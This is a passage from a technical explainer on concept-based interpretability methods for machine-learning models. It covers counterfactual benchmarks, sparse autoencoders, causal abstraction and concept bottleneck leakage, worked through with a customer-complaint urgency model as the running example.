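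The researchers tested eight explanation methods, scoring them with the same kind of error as in the restaurant study and with order-faithfulness. Order-faithfulness measures whether a method correctly identifies which of two changes to the same text has the larger effect on each possible prediction. If the true effects on a score are 30 and 8 points, a method that estimates 12 and 3 gets the sizes wrong but the order right. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

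Seven of the methods can explain individual predictions. Matching used the average of the three closest texts.

| Method | Error, all models | Order-faithfulness, all models | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained to predict the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
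| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching with a network not trained on these data | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

The best matching method clearly beat the other methods overall, but much of its lead came from explaining the models trained on the data. It used a DeBERTa model trained for the same prediction task as the DeBERTa model it explained, which probably helped it find texts that differed in the right ways. For GPT-4o, its error was three times as large and its lead was small.

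The eighth method, a version of Shapley values for concepts, gives only average effects across a data set. Matching also did best at ranking concepts by their average effects, but no method reliably found the most important ones. When GPT-4o judged the personal statements, the three most influential concepts were work experience, education and race. The top three from the best matching method included age instead of race, and the top three from language-model edits included socioeconomic status instead of race. A company that relied on either explanation would not have learned how much race affected the predictions.

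Researchers can also use the known counterfactuals to measure how strongly a model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues found that Llama and GPT-4o were generally less sensitive to demographic concepts than the models trained on the data, and they suspect safety training is the reason. There were exceptions, such as the interviews with nurses, where GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models did.

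### Why the ranking reversed

Language-model edits did better than matching on the restaurant reviews but worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues attribute this to the standard of comparison. In the restaurant study, both the language model and the crowdworkers made limited changes to an existing text, so the language model could score well by editing as people do. In LIBERTy, the correct counterfactual includes changes that follow from the causal model. An editor who sees only James's interview has no reason to move him to intensive care when changing his gender. A female nurse found by matching comes from the same simulated population, so her department already reflects the relationship between gender and department.

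The instructions to the editor matter too. Toker and colleagues tested four versions of them with Gemini 1.5 Pro on the personal statements, using the three models trained on the data.

| Instruction to the editor | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the concept | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Change it and keep all other concepts fixed | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Change it and keep its causes fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
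| Keep shared causes fixed but let consequences change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

They call the last instruction the best and used it in the main comparison, although keeping all other concepts fixed did better in their own figures. Using that instruction instead would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. Letting Gemini work out the consequences made its estimates worse, which suggests that it predicted those consequences incorrectly. Newer models may edit more skillfully, but they would still need information about the population to predict the consequences.

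The ranking of matching methods also varied with the data. Matching with a network trained to predict the outcome worked best on LIBERTy, but a similar approach was hardly better than choosing a review at random on the restaurant reviews. This may be because the approach selects a review with a similar overall rating, which can hide the effect of changing the food or service.

LIBERTy's texts and causal graphs are artificial. Thirteen annotators found the texts fluent and judged most counterfactuals plausible, rating them 4.4 out of 5 on average. They could identify 94% of the concept values on average, but only 85% in the personal statements. Toker and colleagues argue that the causal graphs need not match the real world, because the aim is to measure what drives a model's predictions, and a model still makes real predictions on artificial texts. This justifies using LIBERTy to check effects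 on a model, but the methods that do best on it may not do best on real complaints, where the company would not know the equations and might have few good matches.

For the complaints model, the choice of method depends on which effect the company wants to measure. Editing a complaint is the natural way to estimate how the model would score it if the customer had written the same things without planning to leave. To learn how the model scores the complaints that customers without such plans actually write, the company needs matched complaints or an editor that accounts for how its customers' complaints differ.

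### The cost for one complaint

Suppose the company wants to test five concepts: intent, complexity, politeness, anger and technical knowledge. Each has two alternative values. For intent, the customer could be undecided or could plan to stay. This requires ten rewrites, so with the original there are 11 versions of the complaint. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the company can sample each version 50 times, the number that *Walk the Talk?* uses for its questions. The total is

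$$(1 + 5 \times 2) \times 50 = 550 \text{ model calls}$$

At 0.15 seconds a call, that takes less than a minute and a half. Scoring the 400 words with ProxySPEX could take 27,700 calls. With concepts, the number of calls depends on how many concepts there are, so it would be the same for a complaint ten times as long. If the model always gave the same score to the same text, 11 calls would be enough.

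The rewrites are also cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite.

Fifty samples give only moderate precision. If the model marks a version as urgent about half the time, the observed share has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such versions has a standard error of 10. *Walk the Talk?* improves on this by analyzing many questions together, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size within a data set. Instead of a difference between averages, it measures how far the whole distribution of answers shifts:

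$$\text{effect of } C = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_k)\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here x₁ to x_K are the versions with alternative values, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If the share of "urgent" answers falls from 80% to 50%, the divergence is 0.22. The measure shows how much a concept matters, but not whether the concept makes an urgent answer more or less likely.

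Sampling more outputs from a bad rewrite cannot correct it. The company could instead use its 550 calls to test ten wordings of each change, with five outputs per wording. Each change would still get 50 outputs, as would the original. The result would depend less on any one choice of words, but the company would need 100 rewrites instead of ten.

Changing one concept at a time also misses effects that depend on a combination of concepts. The model may raise the score only when a customer both intends to leave and has a complicated case. The five concepts form 10 pairs, so testing every pair with four rewrites each would add 40 rewrites and 2,000 calls. The method in *Walk the Talk?* changes single concepts and has trouble when concepts are correlated. The paper suggests changing several together as a possible solution.

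The auxiliary language model in *Walk the Talk?* lists the concepts, proposes alternative values and writes the new versions, so nobody has to label a data set first. But its interpretation of "intent to leave" then becomes the proxy for that concept. A rewriter that associates this intent with words like "cancel" might delete those words and keep "After eleven years I am starting to look at what your competitors charge". The score might then hardly change, and the company would conclude that intent doesn't affect it. *Walk the Talk?* reports that its rewriter was generally good but sometimes made errors.

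These errors are easier to find than an annotator's mistakes in thousands of labels, because they are all in the ten rewrites. The rewrites total about 4,000 words, which an employee who knows the company's customers could read in about 20 minutes.

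## Finding concepts inside the model

Rewriting a complaint shows how the model's output responds to a concept. A company with access to the model's internals can also look for the concept there. Each layer of a neural network turns the text into a new list of numbers, called activations. If a layer has 1,000 activations, every complaint is a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Most methods treat a concept as a direction in that space, so a complaint that lies further along it has more of the concept.

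### Directions learned from examples

A concept activation vector is a direction learned from labeled examples. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, credit it as the first concept-based approach to a network's internal states. Finding one for the intent to leave takes four steps:

1. Collect complaints that show an intent to leave and a random selection of others.
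2. Run them all through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them.
4. For each complaint, calculate how fast the urgency score rises as the activations move in that direction.

If a is the list of activations and g is the rest of the model, which turns them into a score, the last step calculates

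$$\text{slope} = \nabla g(a)\cdot v$$

A common summary is the share of inputs for which this slope is positive.

The direction reflects anything that distinguishes the two groups, including properties nobody meant to label. For example, a layer might have two activations, the first tracking intent to leave and the second tracking length. Complaints that show an intent to leave average 4 units higher on the first and, because they are longer, 3 units higher on the second. If both groups are equally spread out in all directions, the classifier gives v = (0.8, 0.6). If the urgency score rises by 10 points per unit of the second activation and does not depend on the first, the slope along v is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so intent appears to matter even though the model uses only length. If all the examples were the same length, v would be (1, 0) and the slope would be zero.

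### Whether the concepts are enough

Several concepts can have positive slopes and still leave out most of what the model uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore ask how accurate the model would be if it had only the concepts to go on. They score each input on every concept and train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from those scores. They then pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the model. The completeness of a set of concepts is

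$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

Suppose a model that sorts complaints into two classes is right 90% of the time, and guessing is right 50% of the time. If predictions from the concepts alone are right 80% of the time, completeness is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75.

Completeness can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose the model marks a complaint as urgent if the customer intends to leave or the case is complex, but not both, because a separate team handles complaints with both. If each concept is present in half of all complaints, independently of the other, knowing only one predicts the decision no better than a coin toss, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0. Together they have a completeness of 1. An average slope for intent to leave could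 be close to zero, because that intent makes a simple complaint urgent and a complex one not urgent.

Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts with the Shapley formula, using completeness as the value function, and call the result ConceptSHAP. Here each concept gets 1/2. These credits describe the model's accuracy over a whole data set, so they don't explain the score of a single complaint.

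The researchers tested the method on a classifier that judged film reviews with 90% accuracy. The method learned four directions by maximizing completeness while keeping the text fragments closest to each direction similar to one another. Together, the four directions had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. The closest fragments were negative for two of the directions and positive for the other two.

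To check that the concepts influence the classifier, Yeh and colleagues added five fragments from one concept to the end of every test review. Fragments with words like "awful" and "waste" lowered the average predicted probability of a positive review from 0.52 to 0.10. Fragments with words like "not" and "too" lowered it only to 0.36, and random sentences hardly changed it. But the second concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.31 compared with 0.28, so a concept's contribution to accuracy can differ from its effect on the output. They suspect that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews, which the first misses.

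### Factoring the activations

Factorization methods also find concepts without labels. They put the activations of many inputs into a table A, with one row per input, and look for a few directions V and amounts U such that

$$A \approx U V^{\top}$$

Suppose a layer has three activations and the method finds the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). An input with activations (2, 3, 5) then contains 2 units of the first concept and 3 of the second.

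The methods differ in which amounts and directions they allow. Fel and colleagues compared three of them on image classifiers. The table gives the results for one network, ResNet50. Instability measures how much the concepts change when the method uses a different part of the data.

| Method | Restriction | Reconstruction error | Share of amounts that are zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
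| K-means clustering | One concept per input | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis | Perpendicular directions | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorization | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Clustering gives stable concepts but cannot describe an input that combines two of them. Principal component analysis reconstructs the activations best, but it uses every concept for every input, and its concepts change a lot with the data. Non-negative factorization is a compromise between the two. Because it can only add concepts together, it tends to find parts, such as the foam and the handle of a coffee cup.

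CRAFT, whose explanations helped people predict the husky classifier but not the fox classifier, applies non-negative factorization to images of one class. It then varies the concept amounts at random and measures each concept's importance by its Sobol index, the share of the variation in the output that comes from that concept. If the output is 30u₁ + 10u₂, and the amounts u₁ and u₂ vary independently and equally, the shares are 900/1,000 and 100/1,000, or 90% and 10%. The shares depend on the squares of the effects, so a concept with a third of the effect gets a ninth of the importance. CRAFT can also factor a concept again into narrower ones, and the analyst decides when to stop.

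### Sparse autoencoders

A layer with 1,000 activations has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more concepts than that if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that even one activation can carry two concepts if both are rare. For example, positive values could represent a billing dispute and negative values sarcasm. A rule that treats positive and negative values separately can recover both concepts, except in the few complaints that contain both. A purely linear rule leaves at least half the variation in each concept unexplained.

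Sparse autoencoders try to recover such overlapping concepts. An encoder turns the activations a into a usually longer list f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of a:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each entry belongs to a unit, which has its own direction in the decoder, and the units together form a dictionary. Researchers usually call the units features or latents. Training minimizes

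$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

where S(f) is a penalty that grows with the number or strength of the active units and λ sets its weight. The penalty makes the dictionary describe each input with a few units, which people can then try to interpret. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behavior. The model itself may not work with units this sparse.

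### Larger dictionaries split concepts

The analyst has to choose the size of the dictionary, and so still has to choose a level of granularity. A small dictionary may have one unit for punctuation, while a larger one has separate units for commas, periods and question marks. One unit for an intent to leave might likewise split into units for threats to cancel, questions about notice periods and comparisons with competitors. Those three units would then share the credit the single unit would have received, as words with the same effect do.

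In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether some dictionary size gives natural units, meaning a unique, complete list of concepts that do not break down further. They compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and two for the newer Gemma 2 2B. The table shows four of the GPT-2 dictionaries.

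| Units in the dictionary | Reconstruction error | Average number of active units |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 35 |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 40 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 44 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 44 |

The error was still falling at the largest size, so even that dictionary left information out. To find out what larger dictionaries add, the researchers inserted single units from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A drop in error meant that the unit carried new information, while a rise meant that the smaller dictionary already covered it. Units whose directions resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error. In the dictionary of 1,536 units, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

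Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six units uses two active units to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine can have a unit for every combination and use only one. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with the nine combined units, even if the network handles color and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 units. It represented each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic units. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the basic units picked the right original unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the basic units explained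 only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many units in the large dictionary are not just sums of simpler ones.

Small dictionaries were incomplete, and large ones contained units that could be broken down. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives natural units and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two small language models and no very large dictionaries. Their results suggest that a larger dictionary would not give natural units, but such units may still exist.

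### General concepts with gaps

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, which produces narrower units that can be found. In absorption, a unit seems to represent a general concept but doesn't activate in some cases because a more specific unit activates instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a unit for female names that responds to "Mary" and "Jane" but not to "Lily", which has its own unit.

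Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that the sparsity penalty causes feature absorption. They built artificial activations from four known concepts and trained an autoencoder with four units. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then let one concept occur only together with another, as "short" occurs only among words that start with S. The unit for the general concept stopped responding whenever the specific concept was present, and the direction of the unit for the specific concept became a mixture of both.

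For example, suppose both concepts have strength 1 and perpendicular directions of length 1, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the units' strengths. When both concepts are present, the penalty for two separate units is 2λ. A single unit pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One unit detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not respond to "short", while a second unit, for the word "short" itself, did. The second unit's direction was only about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction as the first unit's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of that information. Switching off the second unit greatly weakened the model's ability to name the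 word's first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part from that unit's direction.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. In dictionaries with few active units, the first-letter units tended to miss many cases but were usually right when they responded. Those in dictionaries with many active units tended to catch more cases but respond wrongly more often. No dictionary detected first letters as well as a linear classifier trained on labeled examples. For a concept the company can already name and label, a direction learned from examples may therefore be the better detector. A dictionary is more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to label.

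Such a gap could mislead the manager. If a unit for "mentions a cheaper competitor" has absorbed part of the intent to leave, the general intent unit would not activate on "After eleven years I am starting to look at what your competitors charge". The explanation would show no intent to leave, even though the model had detected it.

Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka dictionaries after the Russian dolls, are one proposed remedy. They train dictionaries of several sizes together, with each smaller one contained in the next, and every size has to reconstruct the activations by itself:

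$$\sum_{m}\lVert a - \hat a_m\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

Here $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m units. In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general unit. If that unit is inactive when both concepts are present, the smallest dictionary's squared error is 2 instead of 1. Absorption would reduce the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ but add 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7. Chanin and colleagues used a λ of 0.00003 in their artificial example. The protection against absorption depends on a small dictionary including the general concept, and the analyst still chooses the dictionary sizes.

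Other proposals change the training differently. *Tree SAE* learns units in a hierarchy, with specific units below general ones. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as two forms of the same problem, in which several units share one concept, and penalizes this sharing. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) separates the two more sharply. In splitting, the narrow units together cover everything the broad unit covered. In absorption, the broad unit fails to respond to part of a narrower concept that belongs to it. The company can check for absorption simply by testing the general unit on labeled examples of each narrower concept.

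### Naming what the methods find

Factorization and sparse autoencoders produce unnamed directions. To name one, someone has to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and decide what they have in common. This reverses the process of labeling complaints for intent, where the company started with a concept and needed a way to measure it. The name can be wrong for the same reasons a proxy can. For example, a direction named "intent to leave" may respond to any mention of another company.

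Language models now write many of these names. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the practice, describes an early project in which GPT-4 named all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. To test each name, a language model read it along with some text and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. The predictions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%. Some of the low scores are probably due more to the neurons than to the names, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A high score may also reflect the predicting model's own skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the name.

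That test checks only when a unit responds. A stricter test strengthens or weakens the unit and checks whether the output changes as expected from the unit's name. Feldhus and Kopf note that most automated tests are still of the weaker, correlational kind. This matters because a network may not use a feature, even one with a good description, as Shi and colleagues point out. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A dictionary that looks interpretable is therefore weak evidence about what the model computes.

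### Testing with a simple substitute

The linear substitute that Kumar and Ahuja use to measure faithfulness, introduced at the start, stands in for the final layer of an image classifier. It predicts the score of class i from the concepts alone:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}$$

where $c_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept k in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance that the explanation gives it for class i. The researchers turn these scores into probabilities and add up the absolute differences from the model's own probabilities. Half that sum is the error, which ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common.

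Their check with random concepts started from a perfect explanation, the model's own final-layer weights, which had an error of 0. The error rose to 0.862 with random importances and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. One version of the completeness test scored the random explanation above the perfect one. Its substitute matched the model's top label for 98% of images with the random explanation and 9% with the perfect one. The test trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations, and such a network can produce the model's answer from concepts that explain nothing.

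Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods, each with five concepts per class. The table compares four of them with the random explanation on an object classifier.

| Explanation | Error in probabilities | Same top label as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD, whose concepts are groups of directions | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
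| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 1.3% |

CRAFT's substitute usually chose the right label, but its probabilities were almost as far off as random ones. Kumar and Ahuja judged none of the seven methods faithful, although the sparse autoencoder came closest. On a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, the autoencoder's substitute was off by 3.7 years on average.

The test is hard for methods like CRAFT, which find each class's concepts using only images of that class. It also applies concepts found in husky pictures to pictures of pianos, for example, and the researchers cite this mismatch as one reason for the large errors. Someone who only wants to know why a picture was labeled a husky may not need accurate scores for the other classes. The results also cover only the final layer, where a linear substitute can match the model exactly.

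A network that computes its output from the concepts needs no substitute. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) places a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier and passes only the reconstructed activations to the later layers. It designs those layers so that each class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one picture, for example, the color yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The contributions are therefore faithful by construction, but the company would have to replace its existing model, and the concepts would still need names.

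### More concepts or a readable explanation

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the usual order by choosing the names first. In their method, language-anchored decomposition, a language model proposes 25 visual concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, then scores each concept at each location in the picture. The method keeps these scores fixed in the factorization and learns only the directions that best reproduce the classifier's activations, so each direction has a name from the start.

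The researchers ran insertion and deletion tests on 500 classes of photographs, using concepts instead of features. Higher scores are better on both tests. With 25 concepts, the method scored 0.973 on insertion and 0.902 on deletion, compared with 0.918 and 0.808 for CRAFT. When the method learned the amounts freely instead, its deletion score fell to 0.507, so the names affected which directions it found.

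They also varied the number of concepts.

| Concepts per class | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.956 |

Using more concepts raised the scores, but Akash and colleagues note that it also makes the explanation of each image harder to interpret. They did not measure this effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues found in their experiment that people took longer and recognized a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew from 8 to 32. Going from 50 to 100 concepts is hard to justify, since it doubles the number of concepts to read for a gain of 0.003 in the deletion score.

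Kumar and Ahuja consider evidence like deletion scores unreliable, because removing a concept can create activations unlike any the model normally produces. By their own measure, using more concepts did not always help. Two of the seven methods improved steadily and then leveled off, while several barely improved or got worse.

A concept's name can be wrong for a new image even if it was chosen in advance. Language-anchored decomposition estimates the amount of each concept in the new image from the classifier's activations, without using CLIP again. If the direction for "pointy ears" also responds to pointed leaves, the explanation will list pointy ears for a picture of a plant.

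### When a high-level account summarizes a network

The manager may also want to know how the model uses these concepts to reach its score. One possible account is that the model estimates the customer's intent and the complexity of the case, then adds points for each. Causal abstraction is a standard for testing such high-level accounts. An account meets it if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

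An introduction by researchers at the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed account is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, then adds the third. For the input [1, 3, 5], the subtotal is 4 and the output is 9. For [4, 5, 6], the subtotal is 9. Under this account, replacing the subtotal of 4 with 9 in the first calculation should give an output of 9 + 5 = 14. The researchers then run the network on [1, 3, 5], but overwrite the neuron that supposedly holds the subtotal with its value from [4, 5, 6]. An output of 14 is evidence for the account, and matching outputs for all pairs of inputs would establish it. The share of swaps for which the network's output matches the account's prediction is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

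For the complaints model, the account might be that the score starts at 30 and rises by 30 for an intent to leave and by 20 for a complex case. A complaint with both features would then score 80, and one with neither would score 30. To test the account, the company copies the activations that supposedly represent intent from the second complaint into the first. If they represent only intent, the score should fall to 50. If they also represent complexity, it will fall to 30, and the account fails even though it predicted both original scores correctly.

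It is hard to know which activations to swap, because any group of neurons or directions might represent intent and there are too many to test. The Stanford researchers narrow the search with linear classifiers and feature attribution. Alternatively, they train the network to give the right answers when activations are swapped, which makes it follow the account but changes the model. They report that substitute models built with such interventions achieved the best results at the time on CEBaB, the collection of edited restaurant reviews.

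A deeper objection is that the standard can be too easy to meet if analysts are free to choose how variables match activations. Suppose the adding network has three neurons that copy the inputs 1, 3 and 5, and its output adds all three in one step, so no neuron holds a subtotal. An analyst can still match the subtotal to the sum of the first two neurons and keep their difference fixed during a swap. Changing that sum from 4 to 9 gives 14, as expected if the network adds the first two numbers first. An account in which it adds the last two first also passes, because changing their sum from 8 to 11 gives 12. Both accounts reach 100% accuracy, although they describe different orders of calculation and the network follows neither. If the analyst can use any formula to match variables to activations, the formula can do much of the calculation, and far stranger accounts can pass.

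One reply is to fix the permitted matches before testing and check them on new inputs. If only matches to single neurons are permitted, both accounts of the adding network fail. But the result then depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and superposition gives reason to doubt that they store it in single neurons. Another reply is to accept both accounts, since each correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the subtotal it describes. On this view, a successful test supports predictions about interventions but does not show the order in which the network calculates.

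Both replies work better for numbers than for complaints. Anyone can check that 4 + 5 is 9, but before the company can predict the result of a swap, an annotator has to label which complaints show an intent to leave. The annotator's errors can make a correct account fail or, if the model makes the same errors, let an account with a mislabeled variable pass.

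## Models built to decide through named concepts

A company that has not yet built its model can build the concepts in instead of searching for them later. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first reads a complaint and scores each concept on a fixed list, usually from 0 to 1. The second, the head, computes the decision from those scores alone. The fraud detector in Bogani and colleagues' email experiment worked this way.

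The head is usually a weighted sum. Suppose the company's list contains intent to leave and complexity, and training has produced this head:

$$z = -3 + 3\,\hat c_{\text{intent}} + 2\,\hat c_{\text{complexity}}, \qquad P(\text{urgent}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A complaint that scores 0.9 for intent and 0.8 for complexity gets z = −3 + 2.7 + 1.6 = 1.3, so the probability that it is urgent is 79%. The contributions of intent (2.7) and complexity (1.6) are the exact Shapley values for z relative to a complaint with neither concept, and computing them takes two multiplications.

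An employee can also overrule a score, which researchers call an intervention. If the employee judges the case to be simple and sets complexity to 0, z falls to −0.3 and the probability to 43%.

Training requires complaints with labels for the outcome and for every concept. One loss penalizes wrong decisions and the other penalizes wrong concept scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_Y = -\ln p(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p(c_j \mid x)$$

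Here x is the complaint, y is the correct decision, $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the correct concept values, and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Training averages both losses over all examples. If the complaint above is urgent and shows both concepts, the losses are 0.24 and 0.16.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts:

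- Independent training teaches the first part from the concept labels and the head from the true concept values.
- Sequential training teaches the first part in the same way, but then teaches the head from the scores that the first part produces.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimize $\lambda\mathcal{L}_C + \mathcal{L}_Y$, where λ sets the importance of accurate concept scores.

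### How a concept score picks up other information

Reading the weights explains the decision only if the complexity score measures complexity and nothing else. Any other information in the score is called leakage, and joint training can reward it. Suppose staff treat a complaint as urgent if the case is complex or the customer has a large account, but the company's list of concepts contains only complexity. The four kinds of complaint below are equally common.

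| Complaint | Urgent | Score without leakage | Score with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex case, large account | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Complex case, small account | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Simple case, large account | Yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Simple case, small account | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without leakage, the head cannot distinguish the two kinds of simple case. At best it gives each a 50% chance of being urgent, which makes the average decision loss about 0.35. With leakage, a head with a large enough weight can treat every score above 0.15 as urgent, and the decision loss falls almost to zero. The concept loss rises only from 0.105 to 0.135, so joint training favors the leaking scores unless λ is above about 12. With a larger weight to match, the head could use a smaller gap between the scores, which would raise the concept loss even less. This fits Parisini and colleagues' finding that raising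 λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

The weight on "complexity" now partly reflects account size. An ordinary accuracy check would miss this because both sets of scores identify complex cases perfectly with a cutoff of 0.5. An intervention can expose it. If an employee correctly sets complexity to 0 for a simple case from a large account, the model's decision changes from right to wrong. Correcting every score would lower the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%.

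*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) reports a real case from a model that assesses pain in photographs of sheep. In 12 test images, the model labeled 6 of 11 noses "extended-V", although annotators had labeled all six "shallow-U". The model classified all six sheep as pain-free, and the wrong label added between 0.25 and 0.37 to the pain-free score. The model had learned some visual cue found in pain-free sheep, and the cue appeared in the explanation under the wrong name. The paper links the problem to a shortage of examples, since severe nose states are rare in farm photographs.

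An incomplete concept list is a common cause of leakage but not the only one. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts from the list. They also found more in 7 of 9 comparisons when the outcome depended on the concepts in a way that a weighted sum could not represent. An example is the earlier rule that a complaint is urgent if it has either an intent to leave or a complex case, but not both. The list is complete, but a linear head cannot apply this rule to accurate scores, so training distorts the scores to compensate.

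### Measuring the two kinds of leakage

Task leakage means that a concept's score reveals more about the outcome than the concept's true value does. Parisini and colleagues measure it for concept i as

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone sees the concept. In the example, true complexity removes 38% of the uncertainty about urgency and the leaking score removes all of it, so the measure is 0.62.

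Interconcept leakage means that the scores of two concepts reveal more about each other than the true values do:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\; N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\bigr), \qquad N(a,b) = \frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Here N is mutual information rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the company added account size to its list and scored it accurately, the leaking complexity score would give an interconcept measure of 0.41. Such overlap can help a model, because one score can make up for errors in another. It also lets complexity get credit for the effect of account size, as noise in an annotator's labels did earlier.

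Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask instead what the scores reveal about the outcome once all the true concept values are known:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

This quantity is 0.5 bits in the original example. It would be zero if account size were on the list, because the true values would then determine the outcome, but the task measure for complexity would still be 0.62. Makonnen and colleagues estimate the quantity by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing their prediction losses. They tested this mainly on artificial data with 30 levels of leakage. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all settings, but some were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. Boosted trees gave the most reliable results.

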